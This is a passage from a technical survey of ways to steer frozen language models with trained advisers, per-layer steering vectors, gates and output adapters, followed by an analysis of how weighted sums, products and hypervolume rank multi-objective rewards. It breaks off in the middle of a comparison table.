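Irrelevant advice may also be easier to ignore than bad advice about the task. In the software task, the untrained adviser lowered the agent's score by 8.6 points.

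*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests advisers on newer models. It uses BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which a model has to call the right software tools over several turns. Both trained advisers in the table are 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained adviser | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Prompt from GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
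| Frozen model advises itself | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Adviser trained with GRPO | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Adviser trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The GRPO adviser adds about 4 points, only 1 to 2 more than a fixed prompt from GEPA. Claude does better still when it advises itself, with no training. On other benchmarks, the GRPO adviser trained on BFCL-v3 has mixed effects. For instance, it lowers Claude's success rate on airline customer service from 87.3% to 82.7% but raises its score for choosing tools in another test from 74.2% to 77.9%.

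GRPO gives every note in an attempt the same credit or blame, which is a weakness here. AdviSD adds a second training signal. After an imperfect attempt, another model picks out notes that should have been different and explains why. A copy of the adviser that can see this feedback then serves as a teacher. The adviser learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the feedback.

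AdviSD applies this lesson only where the note seems to have mattered. The adviser computes how probable the frozen model's recorded response was with and without the note, and skips the lesson if the difference is small. Cases where the adviser wrongly stayed silent are exempt from this test. The choice of notes accounts for most of the gain. With the same number of notes picked at random, the scores were 62.9 for Gemini and 60.6 for Claude.

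### Earlier trained advisers

The idea of training a small model to write hints dates back at least to 2023, when Li, Peng and colleagues used T5 models with 220 million or 750 million parameters in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*. For news summaries, the hint is a list of keywords that the summary should cover. The small model first learns from keywords in human-written summaries. PPO then trains it further, with a reward for how closely ChatGPT's summary matches the human one.

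This raised the summary scores by only 1 to 2 points. It worked much better for booking dialogues, where the hint states what the next reply should do, such as offer a hotel or ask about the area. With 80 training dialogues, ChatGPT's combined score rose from 68.4 to 82.8 after supervised training and to 96.7 after reinforcement learning. The combined score is a weighted sum that adds half of each of two success rates to BLEU, a measure of word overlap. All of the gain came from the success rates. Oddly, BLEU fell slightly, from 10.5 to 10.2, even though the training reward was a version of BLEU.

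*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger adviser, Llama-3-8B, which breaks a problem into parts, writes a plan or summarises a user's history. The adviser first learns to imitate guidance written by GPT-4. It then writes several pieces of guidance for each problem, and the program marks each one as good or bad according to whether the frozen model succeeded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the adviser to make the good guidance in each pair more likely than the bad, relative to the previous version of the adviser. The new adviser generates new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

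GPT-3.5's success rate on 134 simulated household tasks rose from 81.3% with the unoptimised adviser to 95.5% after training. The last round of training added one completed task. On grade-school maths, most of the improvement came before the preference training, which raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.1%. Li, Zhuang and colleagues also reused an adviser with other closed models. For example, the adviser raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at predicting how a user would tag films from 36.8% to 50.4%, but the version without preference training reached 50.5%.

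Asawa and colleagues dropped the supervised start, so their adviser can learn things no one has written down, like Matei's preference for ten words. But the adviser has to produce useful advice by chance before GRPO can reinforce it, which is why the hint about length reduced training so much. Some newer work has gone back to a supervised start. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), for example, first trains its adviser on advice written after the outcome is known.

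### The limit set by the frozen model

How close can prompting get to fine-tuning? Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, study a prompter, a small model that rewrites the user's prompt before the frozen model sees it. They split the shortfall in average reward, *J*, into two parts:

$$J_{\text{tuned}} - J_{\text{prompter}} = (J_{\text{tuned}} - J_{\text{frozen}}) + (J_{\text{frozen}} - J_{\text{prompter}})$$

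The first part is the gain from fine-tuning the frozen model, which the prompter can't change. The second part is negative when the prompter helps. To match fine-tuning, the prompter has to improve the frozen model's performance by as much as fine-tuning would.

For the best prompter ρ\* under a penalty for drifting from its starting version ρ<sub>0</sub>, Trivedi and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most

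$$r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[d(\pi^*,\pi_F)] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[d(\pi_F(\cdot\mid x),\pi_F(\cdot\mid x'))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)]$$

Here *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward, and *d* measures how much two output distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The first term compares the fine-tuned model π\* with the frozen model π<sub>F</sub>. The second measures how much the starting prompter's rewrites, *x*′, change the frozen model's outputs. The third, which is subtracted, is the penalty strength λ times how far the prompter has drifted from its starting version. It is subtracted because ρ\* is optimal, so training must have raised the reward by at least the size of the penalty.

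This is an upper bound, so it limits how badly the best prompter can do but does not prove that prompting must fall short. Trivedi and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work. For any one input, the prompter's average reward is a weighted average of the frozen model's rewards with each possible prompt, so it cannot exceed the reward for the best prompt. Training the prompter therefore won't help if no prompt gets a good answer from the model.

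The adviser can raise this ceiling by over-advising, which means putting the answer itself in the prompt. The frozen model then only has to copy the answer, so performance is limited by what the adviser can work out on its own.

In Trivedi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 compared answers with and without the prompter in 12 settings, with 100 samples each. Answers with the prompter won in 11 settings and tied 46 to 46 in the other, and their average rewards were close to those of fine-tuned models. On Kalamang, Asawa and colleagues compared training a 3-billion-parameter adviser with training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it advised. Training Qwen2.5 directly gave better results, but the adviser achieved most of the gain.

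### What counts as small

A 7-billion-parameter adviser is small only compared with frontier models. It has more than 2,000 times as many trainable parameters as RLPrompt's network and is over four times the size of the largest model that RLPrompt steered in 2022. Training all of it at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 112 GB of memory, not counting the memory for generating samples. Asawa and colleagues used a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

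The smaller prompter in Trivedi and colleagues' Align-Pro paper has 1.5 billion parameters, but the survey *RLHF* (2025) lists Align-Pro's prompter at about 20 million.

The adviser also has to run for every input, so the developer must keep hosting it. Singhal and colleagues instead trained a model that writes fixed prompts, so it isn't needed once the prompts are written. On puzzles, that model's prompts added 5.5 points before training and 16.8 after, so training accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

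## Steering through activations and through next-word probabilities

Prompts and advice can only change the text that the frozen model reads. A developer with more access can also change the model's activations or its next-word probabilities. The trainable part can then be as small as a few thousand numbers per layer.

### One vector per layer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents the token in its context. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The simplest trained intervention adds a fixed vector after a layer:

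$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \delta_\ell$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the hidden state after layer ℓ and δ<sub>ℓ</sub> is a vector of the same length. Training changes only the δ<sub>ℓ</sub> vectors, which are the same for every token of every input.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train such vectors in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. One vector per layer adds 131,072 parameters to the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B, an increase of about 0.0016%.

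The frozen model and the vectors together are the policy, and its actions are the tokens of the answer. No separate network samples the vectors. For each problem, the program samples between 16 and 128 solutions. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it has the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise, and the program subtracts the group's average from each reward. This is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Training backpropagates the gradient through the frozen model to the vectors, so the developer needs the model's weights.

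The table shows results for training and testing on the same dataset. GSM8K contains grade-school problems and MATH contains competition problems. The last column gives the vectors' gain as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Test | Before | Vectors | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
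| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

According to the abstract of the published version, the vectors match full fine-tuning, but in these earlier results they fall short in six of the eight cases, by 1.6 to 6.6 points. A poster for the published version, *Think small* by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, supports the claim better. The steered and fully tuned versions of each of seven models differ by at most 2.4 points in their average score over six maths benchmarks.

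The shares also look more impressive because some starting scores are so low. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on grade-school problems rose from almost zero to three-quarters, but the untrained model could probably solve more of them than its score suggests and rarely put its answers in the required box. If so, part of the gain comes from learning the format.

The same group's next paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), uses harder problems. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 14.3 to 42.9 with vectors in every layer and to 43.8 with full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 11.7 to 25.8 with vectors and to 26.4 with full fine-tuning.

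Those starting scores are for answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities. When the untrained models always pick the most probable token, they score 24.8 and 21.5. For Llama, this change alone gives 9.8 of the 14.7 points that full fine-tuning gains. Full fine-tuning also benefits from this change. In that setting, it scores 46.0 on the Qwen model, compared with 42.6 for the vectors.

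### What the vectors do

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues also trained one vector at a time to see what it does at each layer. A single vector in the middle of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the model's score from 14.3 to 40.1, about 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while a vector at the last layer raised it to only 29.4.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix *U* to get a score for each token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector changes the scores to

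$$U(h+\delta) = Uh + U\delta$$

The term *U*δ doesn't depend on *h*, so the vector gives each token the same bonus or penalty at every position. In the Qwen model, the main effect was to make answers more likely to start with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

In Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap to full fine-tuning. When the model always picked the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. A plausible reason is that the vector keeps changing the scores after the first word, when this is no longer necessary.

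The vector at the second-to-last layer still passes through one more layer, which has an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron that processes each token separately. When the vector was added after the attention part instead, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Vectors trained at that later point did about as well as those trained before attention, so attention doesn't seem to matter much here. The Qwen vector made words such as "calculations" more likely where the model would have written "solution". It also made line breaks and Python comment markers more likely, and these often come before a block of maths.

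### Moving vectors between models

A vector fits only models with the same hidden size, and its numbers have no obvious meaning in an unrelated model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues therefore tested transfer between the base, instruction-tuned and maths-tuned versions of the same model. They scored each transfer on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means the same gain as the recipient model gets from its own vectors.

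Vectors trained on a base model worked fairly well on the instruction-tuned version, with scores of 0.94 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.28 to 0.38 on the base model. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, with a score of −0.34. The median over all 14 transfers was about a third of the full gain.

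Vectors made without reinforcement learning can also fail to transfer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controls cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model, but it didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained to imitate a reasoning model.

### Vectors copied from a tuned model

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that one vector per controlled layer recovers over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most of their tasks, which include maths, science, code and instruction following. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, they placed vectors at 16 layers, for a total of 40,960 trainable numbers.

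However, Cai and colleagues trained these vectors by distillation, not reinforcement learning. They first tuned the model in the usual way, then used the tuned model as a teacher. The student is the frozen model with the vectors, and training changes the vectors so that the student's next-token probabilities move towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward gives it one number for a whole answer.

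The 85% figure therefore measures how small a set of numbers can hold the gain, not whether reinforcement learning could find those numbers directly. The developer still has to do the full tuning run first. The two papers on maths provide direct evidence that reinforcement learning can find such numbers, and Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) provide it for image generators in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. On six image models, vectors copied from tuned models recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain. On two of the tasks, they also trained vectors directly with the reward, which improved results slightly more than ordinary tuning did.

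Cai and colleagues found that copying works only when the teacher is close to the student. With teachers not trained by reinforcement learning, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only a little, so a fixed shift can imitate it, but larger changes require different corrections for different inputs.

More than one direction works. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues had tried something similar at two individual layers and found that neither new vector matched the original.

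### A gate that decides when to push

Fixed vectors work well in the lower and middle layers but badly near the output. Cai and colleagues measured gradients of similar size at both depths, so weak training signals don't explain the difference. Longer training didn't help much.

Their explanation is that a vector needs later layers to turn it into something useful. In the middle of the network, the remaining layers mix the same vector with different hidden states, so its effect can depend on the context. Near the output, little processing remains, so the vector acts more like a fixed bonus for certain words. The late vectors that Cai and colleagues trained favour words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". These words help when the model should reconsider a step, but the vector promotes them everywhere.

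A small gate fixes much of this problem by making the strength of the push depend on the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \delta(h), \qquad \delta(h) = B\,\sigma(A h)$$

In the smallest version, called rank 1, *A* is a row of numbers as long as the hidden state and *B* is a column of the same length. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply *A* and *h* to get a single number, which measures how strongly the hidden state matches a learned pattern.
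2. Apply σ, which squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply *B* by the result and add it to the hidden state.

For example, *B* might push the model towards writing "Wait". The gate could then be close to 1 at the end of a doubtful calculation and close to 0 in the middle of a sentence.

With a hidden size of 4,096, *A* and *B* have 4,096 parameters each, so the gate has 8,192 per layer. RLPrompt's network has nearly 380 times that many. Training starts with *B* at zero, so at first the gate changes nothing.

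The rank-1 gate improved performance at all four late layers where Cai and colleagues tried it. To check that the extra parameters weren't responsible, they trained a version with as many parameters but a constant in place of σ(*Ah*), and it didn't give the same improvement. The gates near the output mostly took values close to 0 or 1, while those in earlier layers used the whole range. Using 16 such patterns and directions instead of one brought performance closer to that of tuning the whole layer. At a hidden size of 4,096, that takes 131,072 parameters, as many as a fixed vector at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

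The gate is closely related to LoRA. As Meral and colleagues point out, a rank-1 LoRA update also adds a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input, but without σ. Cai and colleagues trained their gates by distillation too, so their experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning alone would find a good gate.

### New ability or old ability?

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning skills that the model already has. They start from the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features, and argue that if adding vectors is enough to solve the problems, the model must already have had the skill. Most of the conclusion depends on that assumption.

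A better argument is that the vectors are the same for every problem. They contain no information about the particular problem being solved, so the frozen weights must do the solving. The "To" experiment supports the same conclusion, because a model can't learn any mathematics from a single word.

I think the evidence favours existing ability for these tasks and for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

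Cai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try but did not widen the range of problems they could solve. This evidence doesn't rule out new skills from longer or different training. Fixed vectors fail to copy teachers that differ more from the student, so they may have succeeded here partly because these training runs changed the model so little.

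### Multiplying word probabilities

An adapter on the output leaves the inside of the model alone and changes the probabilities from which it draws the next token. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, use a second, smaller language model as the adapter. At each step, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every token:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p_{LM}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;p_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

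Here *p<sub>LM</sub>* is the frozen model, *p<sub>φ</sub>* is the adapter, *y<sub><t</sub>* is the text so far, and *Z* is the sum of the products over the vocabulary, which makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a review begins "The service was" and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Frozen model | Adapter | Product | Divided by *Z* = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
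| slow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| lovely | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The adapter makes the least likely word the most likely. Either the adapter or the frozen model can also block a word by giving it a probability near zero, which helps keep the text fluent. An adapter that gave every word the same probability would change nothing.

Training uses reinforcement learning on text drawn from the combined distribution, but updates only the adapter. The logarithm of the formula shows what this requires:

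$$\log p(y_t) = \log p_{LM}(y_t) + \log p_\phi(y_t) - \log\sum_w p_{LM}(w)\,p_\phi(w)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the adapter, so no gradient has to pass through the frozen model. Computing the last term requires the frozen model's probability for every word *w*, not just the one drawn.

Running a very large model throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Lu and colleagues replace it with either a smaller model from the same family or a small model trained on the large one's outputs. After training, they attach the adapter to the large model.

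One test measures toxicity by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt and recording the worst toxicity score, from 0 to 1. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) averaged 0.275. An adapter trained with GPT-2 reduced this to 0.150 without further training, and one trained with an imitation of GPT-3 reduced it to 0.101. The same scoring tool provided both the reward and the test score, which could make the adapter look better than it is, but human evaluators also favoured it.

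On GPT-2-large, the adapter reached 0.138, better than the 0.196 from tuning the model's own weights with the same algorithm. But the adapter in that comparison was a copy of GPT-2-large, so the combined system had twice as many parameters as the tuned model. The GPT-3 results are better evidence that a small adapter is enough, because a distilled GPT-2, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, worked about as well as the larger adapter.

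In another test, the model must write a fluent sentence and include a list of keywords in a given order. Lu and colleagues use the product of coverage and fluency as the reward for these two goals. Coverage is 1 if all the keywords appear in the right order and 0 otherwise, so a sentence with missing or misordered keywords gets no reward, as with the adviser's reward for fixing bugs.

| Model | Coverage | Fluency |
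|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0 | 94.9 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3 with adapter | 88.5 | 92.6 |

The adapter more than doubled coverage and lowered fluency by only 2.3 points. Human raters still rated GPT-4's sentences slightly higher, at 2.96 out of 3 against 2.88. Lu and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning GPT-3 at $156.82 and the cost of their method at $28.59. The second figure covers only the GPT-3 outputs used to train the stand-in, not the computing time for training the stand-in and the adapter.

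### Letting the user choose the weights

An adapter trained on one fixed reward has one fixed trade-off. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the trade-off after training, for example with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Its small model takes these weights as input and uses them to change a small matrix inside the network. As in Lu and colleagues' method, *PARM* combines the small model's next-token probabilities with those of the frozen model. An extra setting controls how strongly the small model counts.

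PARM's small model is a reward model that scores each token as the text is generated, rather than scoring only the finished text. It is trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, on pairs of answers in which one is better on a given objective. Training draws random weights and minimises the weighted sum of the losses for the separate objectives, and the weights to use in practice are chosen later.

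An earlier method, GenARM, trained a separate reward model for each objective and had to run all of them for every token, whereas PARM needs only one. Lin, Jiang and colleagues report that PARM follows the user's weights more closely and produces better sets of trade-offs, as measured by hypervolume. A PARM with 7 billion parameters could also steer a frozen model with 65 billion.

A developer could train one vector for each goal and add them in the desired proportions. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tried adding vectors in a chess-playing network, with one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers). Each vector improved its own tactic, and the average improvement roughly doubled when all three were active. But these tactics don't conflict the way content and style do, so this is an easy case.

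### Access, cost and transfer

| Design | Access needed | Extra work | Use with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Text | A few more tokens to read | Any model, with mixed results |
| Text advice | Text | A note from the adviser for each input | Any model, with mixed results |
| Vector or gate | Hidden states, and weights for training | A tiny calculation at each steered layer | Same hidden size, best within a family |
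| Output adapter | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | A run of the small model for every token | Same vocabulary |

Vectors need by far the least computation. A rank-1 gate takes about 8,000 multiplications for the pattern and the push together, compared with billions for the rest of the model. An output adapter needs much more, since computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter PARM adds about 11% to the computation of a 65-billion-parameter model, while the GPT-2-large adapter doubles the computation of GPT-2-large.

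Output adapters are harder to use through a commercial API than one would expect from the formula. APIs that return token probabilities usually return them only for the few most likely tokens. The program running the adapter also has to choose each token and send it back before it can get the next probabilities, which is slow over a network.

A developer who can train steering vectors already has the model's weights and could use LoRA, which did better in most of Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparisons. The reasons to choose vectors are that they are small and easy to switch off, but training them still requires sampling thousands of answers from the full model.

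## How each rule turns several rewards into one number

RLPrompt adds its rewards, the software adviser multiplies them, and PARM uses a weighted sum with weights that the user sets. These rules can disagree about which prompt is better. Suppose a frozen model rewrites sentences, and each output gets a content score and a style score between 0 and 1. Two prompts give these invented results:

- Prompt P gives one output with scores (0.9, 0.2) and one with (0.2, 0.9).
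- Prompt Q gives two outputs with scores (0.5, 0.5).

Each of P's outputs does half the job well and fails at the other half. Q's outputs are mediocre at both.

### Weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each of the *m* rewards by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_mr_m$$

With two weights of 0.5, this is the average. Both of P's outputs score 0.55 and both of Q's score 0.50, so P wins.

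In a weighted sum with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in style makes up for a loss of 0.1 in content, even if the output has almost no content left. P averages 0.55 on both rewards and Q averages 0.50 on both, so P wins whatever the weights. A policy's average score depends only on its average for each reward, so it doesn't reflect how lopsided P's outputs are. Weighted sums also can't reach some trade-offs on the Pareto front, which is a separate problem.

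### Product

The product reward multiplies each output's scores together and averages the products. Both of P's outputs score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and both of Q's score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Q now gets the higher reward.

The gradient of the product explains the difference:

$$\nabla(r_1r_2) = r_2\nabla r_1 + r_1\nabla r_2$$

The gradient of the product weights each reward's gradient by the other reward, so the weaker reward gets the larger weight. For the output with scores (0.9, 0.2), another 0.1 of style raises the product by 0.09, but another 0.1 of content raises it by only 0.02. The average rises by 0.05 in both cases. The effect is similar in reinforcement learning, even though it doesn't differentiate a text's scores, because sampled outputs that improve on the weaker score get the larger increase in reward.

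It matters that the multiplication comes before the averaging. P's average scores multiply to 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, which would beat Q. The two orders are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1r_2] = \mathbb{E}[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}[r_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the two rewards tend to be high on the same outputs. For P it is −0.1225, which brings 0.3025 down to 0.18. The mean product is therefore larger when the average rewards are high and when the same outputs score well on both.

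In a product, a single zero makes the whole reward zero, as it did when the software agent failed to fix a bug. Improving the other scores then doesn't raise the reward. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive reward, even though both are bad.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a number for a whole set of reward vectors. The developer chooses a reference point *b*, a corner that represents the worst acceptable scores. Each reward vector then defines a box that stretches from *b* to that vector, and the hypervolume of a set *S* is the size of the region that the boxes cover together:

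$$H(S) = \text{size}\Big(\bigcup_{r\in S}\,[b_1,r_1]\times\dots\times[b_m,r_m]\Big)$$

With two rewards the size is an area, and with three it is a volume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, give the same formula for costs, where lower is better and the reference point is an upper bound.

If the set has only one vector, there is only one box, and its size is the product of its sides:

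$$H(\{r\}) = (r_1-b_1)(r_2-b_2)\cdots(r_m-b_m)$$

Each output's rewards define a box that extends from the reference point, with one side per reward. When the reference point is zero, the box's volume is the product of the rewards, so hypervolume equals the product reward for a single output. The two rules differ only when there are several outputs. The mean product averages the volumes of the boxes, while hypervolume is the total volume they cover, with any overlap counted once.

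With a reference point of (0, 0), P's two boxes each have an area of 0.18 and overlap in a 0.2 × 0.2 square, so P's hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32. Q's two boxes coincide, so its second output adds nothing and its hypervolume is 0.25. P again scores higher because its outputs differ.

Researchers value hypervolume mainly because it agrees with dominance. If one set of vectors strictly dominates another, the dominating set always has the higher hypervolume, and Guerreiro and colleagues say that only indicators based on hypervolume have this property. The property doesn't help compare P and Q, because no output of either prompt dominates any output of the other.

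### Moving the reference point

If the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), each of P's boxes has zero height or zero width, so P's hypervolume falls to 0. Q still has 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the ranking reverses. For a reference point of (*b*, *b*), the ranking switches at *b* = 0.0875.

Published examples also show that moving the reference point can reverse which of two solution sets has the larger hypervolume. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets whose hypervolumes are 11 and 19 when the reference point is (6, 6), but 96 and 94 when it is (11, 11). In *Dominance Move* (2017), the hypervolumes are 44 and 40 when the reference point is (11, 9), but 48 and 49 when it is (10, 11).

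A common rule places the reference point slightly beyond the worst values found. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a margin of one tenth of the range on each objective. The scores of P and Q range from 0.2 to 0.9, so this rule gives (0.13, 0.13), and Q wins by 0.137 to 0.103. From zero, which is the worst possible score and an equally natural choice, P wins. If the user has no clear preference, there is no agreed way to choose, according to *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*

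With a single output, the reference point works like a dial between the average and the worst score. Miranda and Von Zuben (2016), in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, take the logarithm of the box size, which turns the product into a sum of logarithms. In terms of rewards, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log H = \sum_i \frac{1}{r_i-b_i}\,\nabla r_i$$

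Each reward's weight is one divided by its distance from the reference point. For the output (0.9, 0.2), where 0.2 is the style score, the style reward gets 82% of the total weight when the reference point is (0, 0). It gets 99% when the point is (0.19, 0.19), just below the style score, and 52% when the point is (−10, −10). Miranda and Von Zuben prove that the normalised gradient approaches that of the average as the reference point moves farther away, and that only the worst score counts in the limit as the point moves up to that score.

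Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as moving the reference point. If a developer changes the scale from 0–1 to 1–2 and still multiplies the scores, P's mean product becomes 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 and Q's becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. P now scores higher on the product too, although the outputs haven't changed.

With the weighted sum, by contrast, adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect which prompt wins, but multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10. A reward whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum even when the weights are equal. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four rewards, calls this problem variance hijacking. The product avoids this form of the problem because multiplying one reward by 10 multiplies every product by 10, which doesn't change the ranking.

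Hypervolume has the same advantage only if the reference point moves with the scale. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) gives an extreme example with two objectives to minimise, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.00001, and a reference point of 1.1 for both. Improving the second objective from its worst value to the best 1% of its range increases the hypervolume by only about 0.0009%, so an optimiser could ignore that objective and lose almost no hypervolume.

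### One lucky output

In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) extended RLPrompt to three conflicting rewards and used hypervolume as one of the training signals. They sampled 128 outputs for each pair of prompt and input, and used the hypervolume of the outputs' reward vectors as the reward. They noted that a single outlier can dominate the hypervolume.

Prompt R is an extreme case. It gives 127 outputs with scores of (0.1, 0.1) and one with (0.9, 0.9).

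| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Mean product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Hypervolume from (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

R scores far worse than the other prompts on the average and the mean product, but far better on hypervolume. The good output's box contains all the others, so the 127 bad outputs add nothing to the hypervolume. Moving the reference point doesn't change this, because the good output lies far above it in either case. The hypervolume of a set therefore rewards spread and the set's best members, not balance in every output.

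This also makes hypervolume a noisy reward. If R has a 1 in 128 chance of giving the good output each time, a batch of 128 outputs includes at least one good output 63% of the time. The same prompt gets a reward of 0.81 in those batches and 0.01 in the rest. With batches of eight, it gets 0.81 only 6% of the time. The expected mean product is 0.016 for any batch size.

The number of samples can determine whether P or Q scores higher. If P gives one of its two outputs at random, its expected hypervolume is 0.18 with one sample, 0.25 with two and 0.285 with three. Q's is always 0.25, so Q scores higher with one sample, they tie with two, and P scores higher with three or more. Extra samples can raise a hypervolume but never lower it, so a comparison between prompts is fair only if each has the same number of outputs.

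### A separate number for each output

A policy that writes prompts needs one reward per prompt, and the hypervolume of the prompt's outputs can serve as that reward. When GRPO trains a model on its own answers, each answer in the group needs its own reward.

One option is the hypervolume contribution, which is how much the group's hypervolume would fall without that answer. The other is the additive epsilon indicator, which compares two reward vectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, use it to train a model that recommends exercises to students. They define it as

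$$I(r_j, r_i) = \max_k\,(r_{i,k} - r_{j,k})$$

where *k* runs over the objectives. The result is the smallest amount that, added to every score in *r<sub>j</sub>*, would make *r<sub>j</sub>* at least as good as *r<sub>i</sub>* on every objective. For example, (0.9, 0.2) needs 0.3 to match (0.5, 0.5), because its style score is 0.3 too low. In the other direction, (0.5, 0.5) needs 0.4 to match the content score of 0.9. The result is zero or negative if *r<sub>j</sub>* is already at least as good everywhere.

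An answer's fitness combines its comparisons with all the others in the group:

$$F_i = -\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{I(r_j,r_i)}{\kappa}\right)$$

The penalty is large when other answers could match answer *i* with little or no improvement, and small when they would need a lot. The constant κ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as the improvement needed grows. Computing the penalties requires comparing every pair of answers, which takes little time for the small groups that GRPO uses.

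The table applies each rule to a group made up of P's two outputs and one of Q's. The contributions use a reference point of (0, 0), and κ is 0.5.

| Output | Average | Product | Hypervolume contribution | Epsilon fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.70 |
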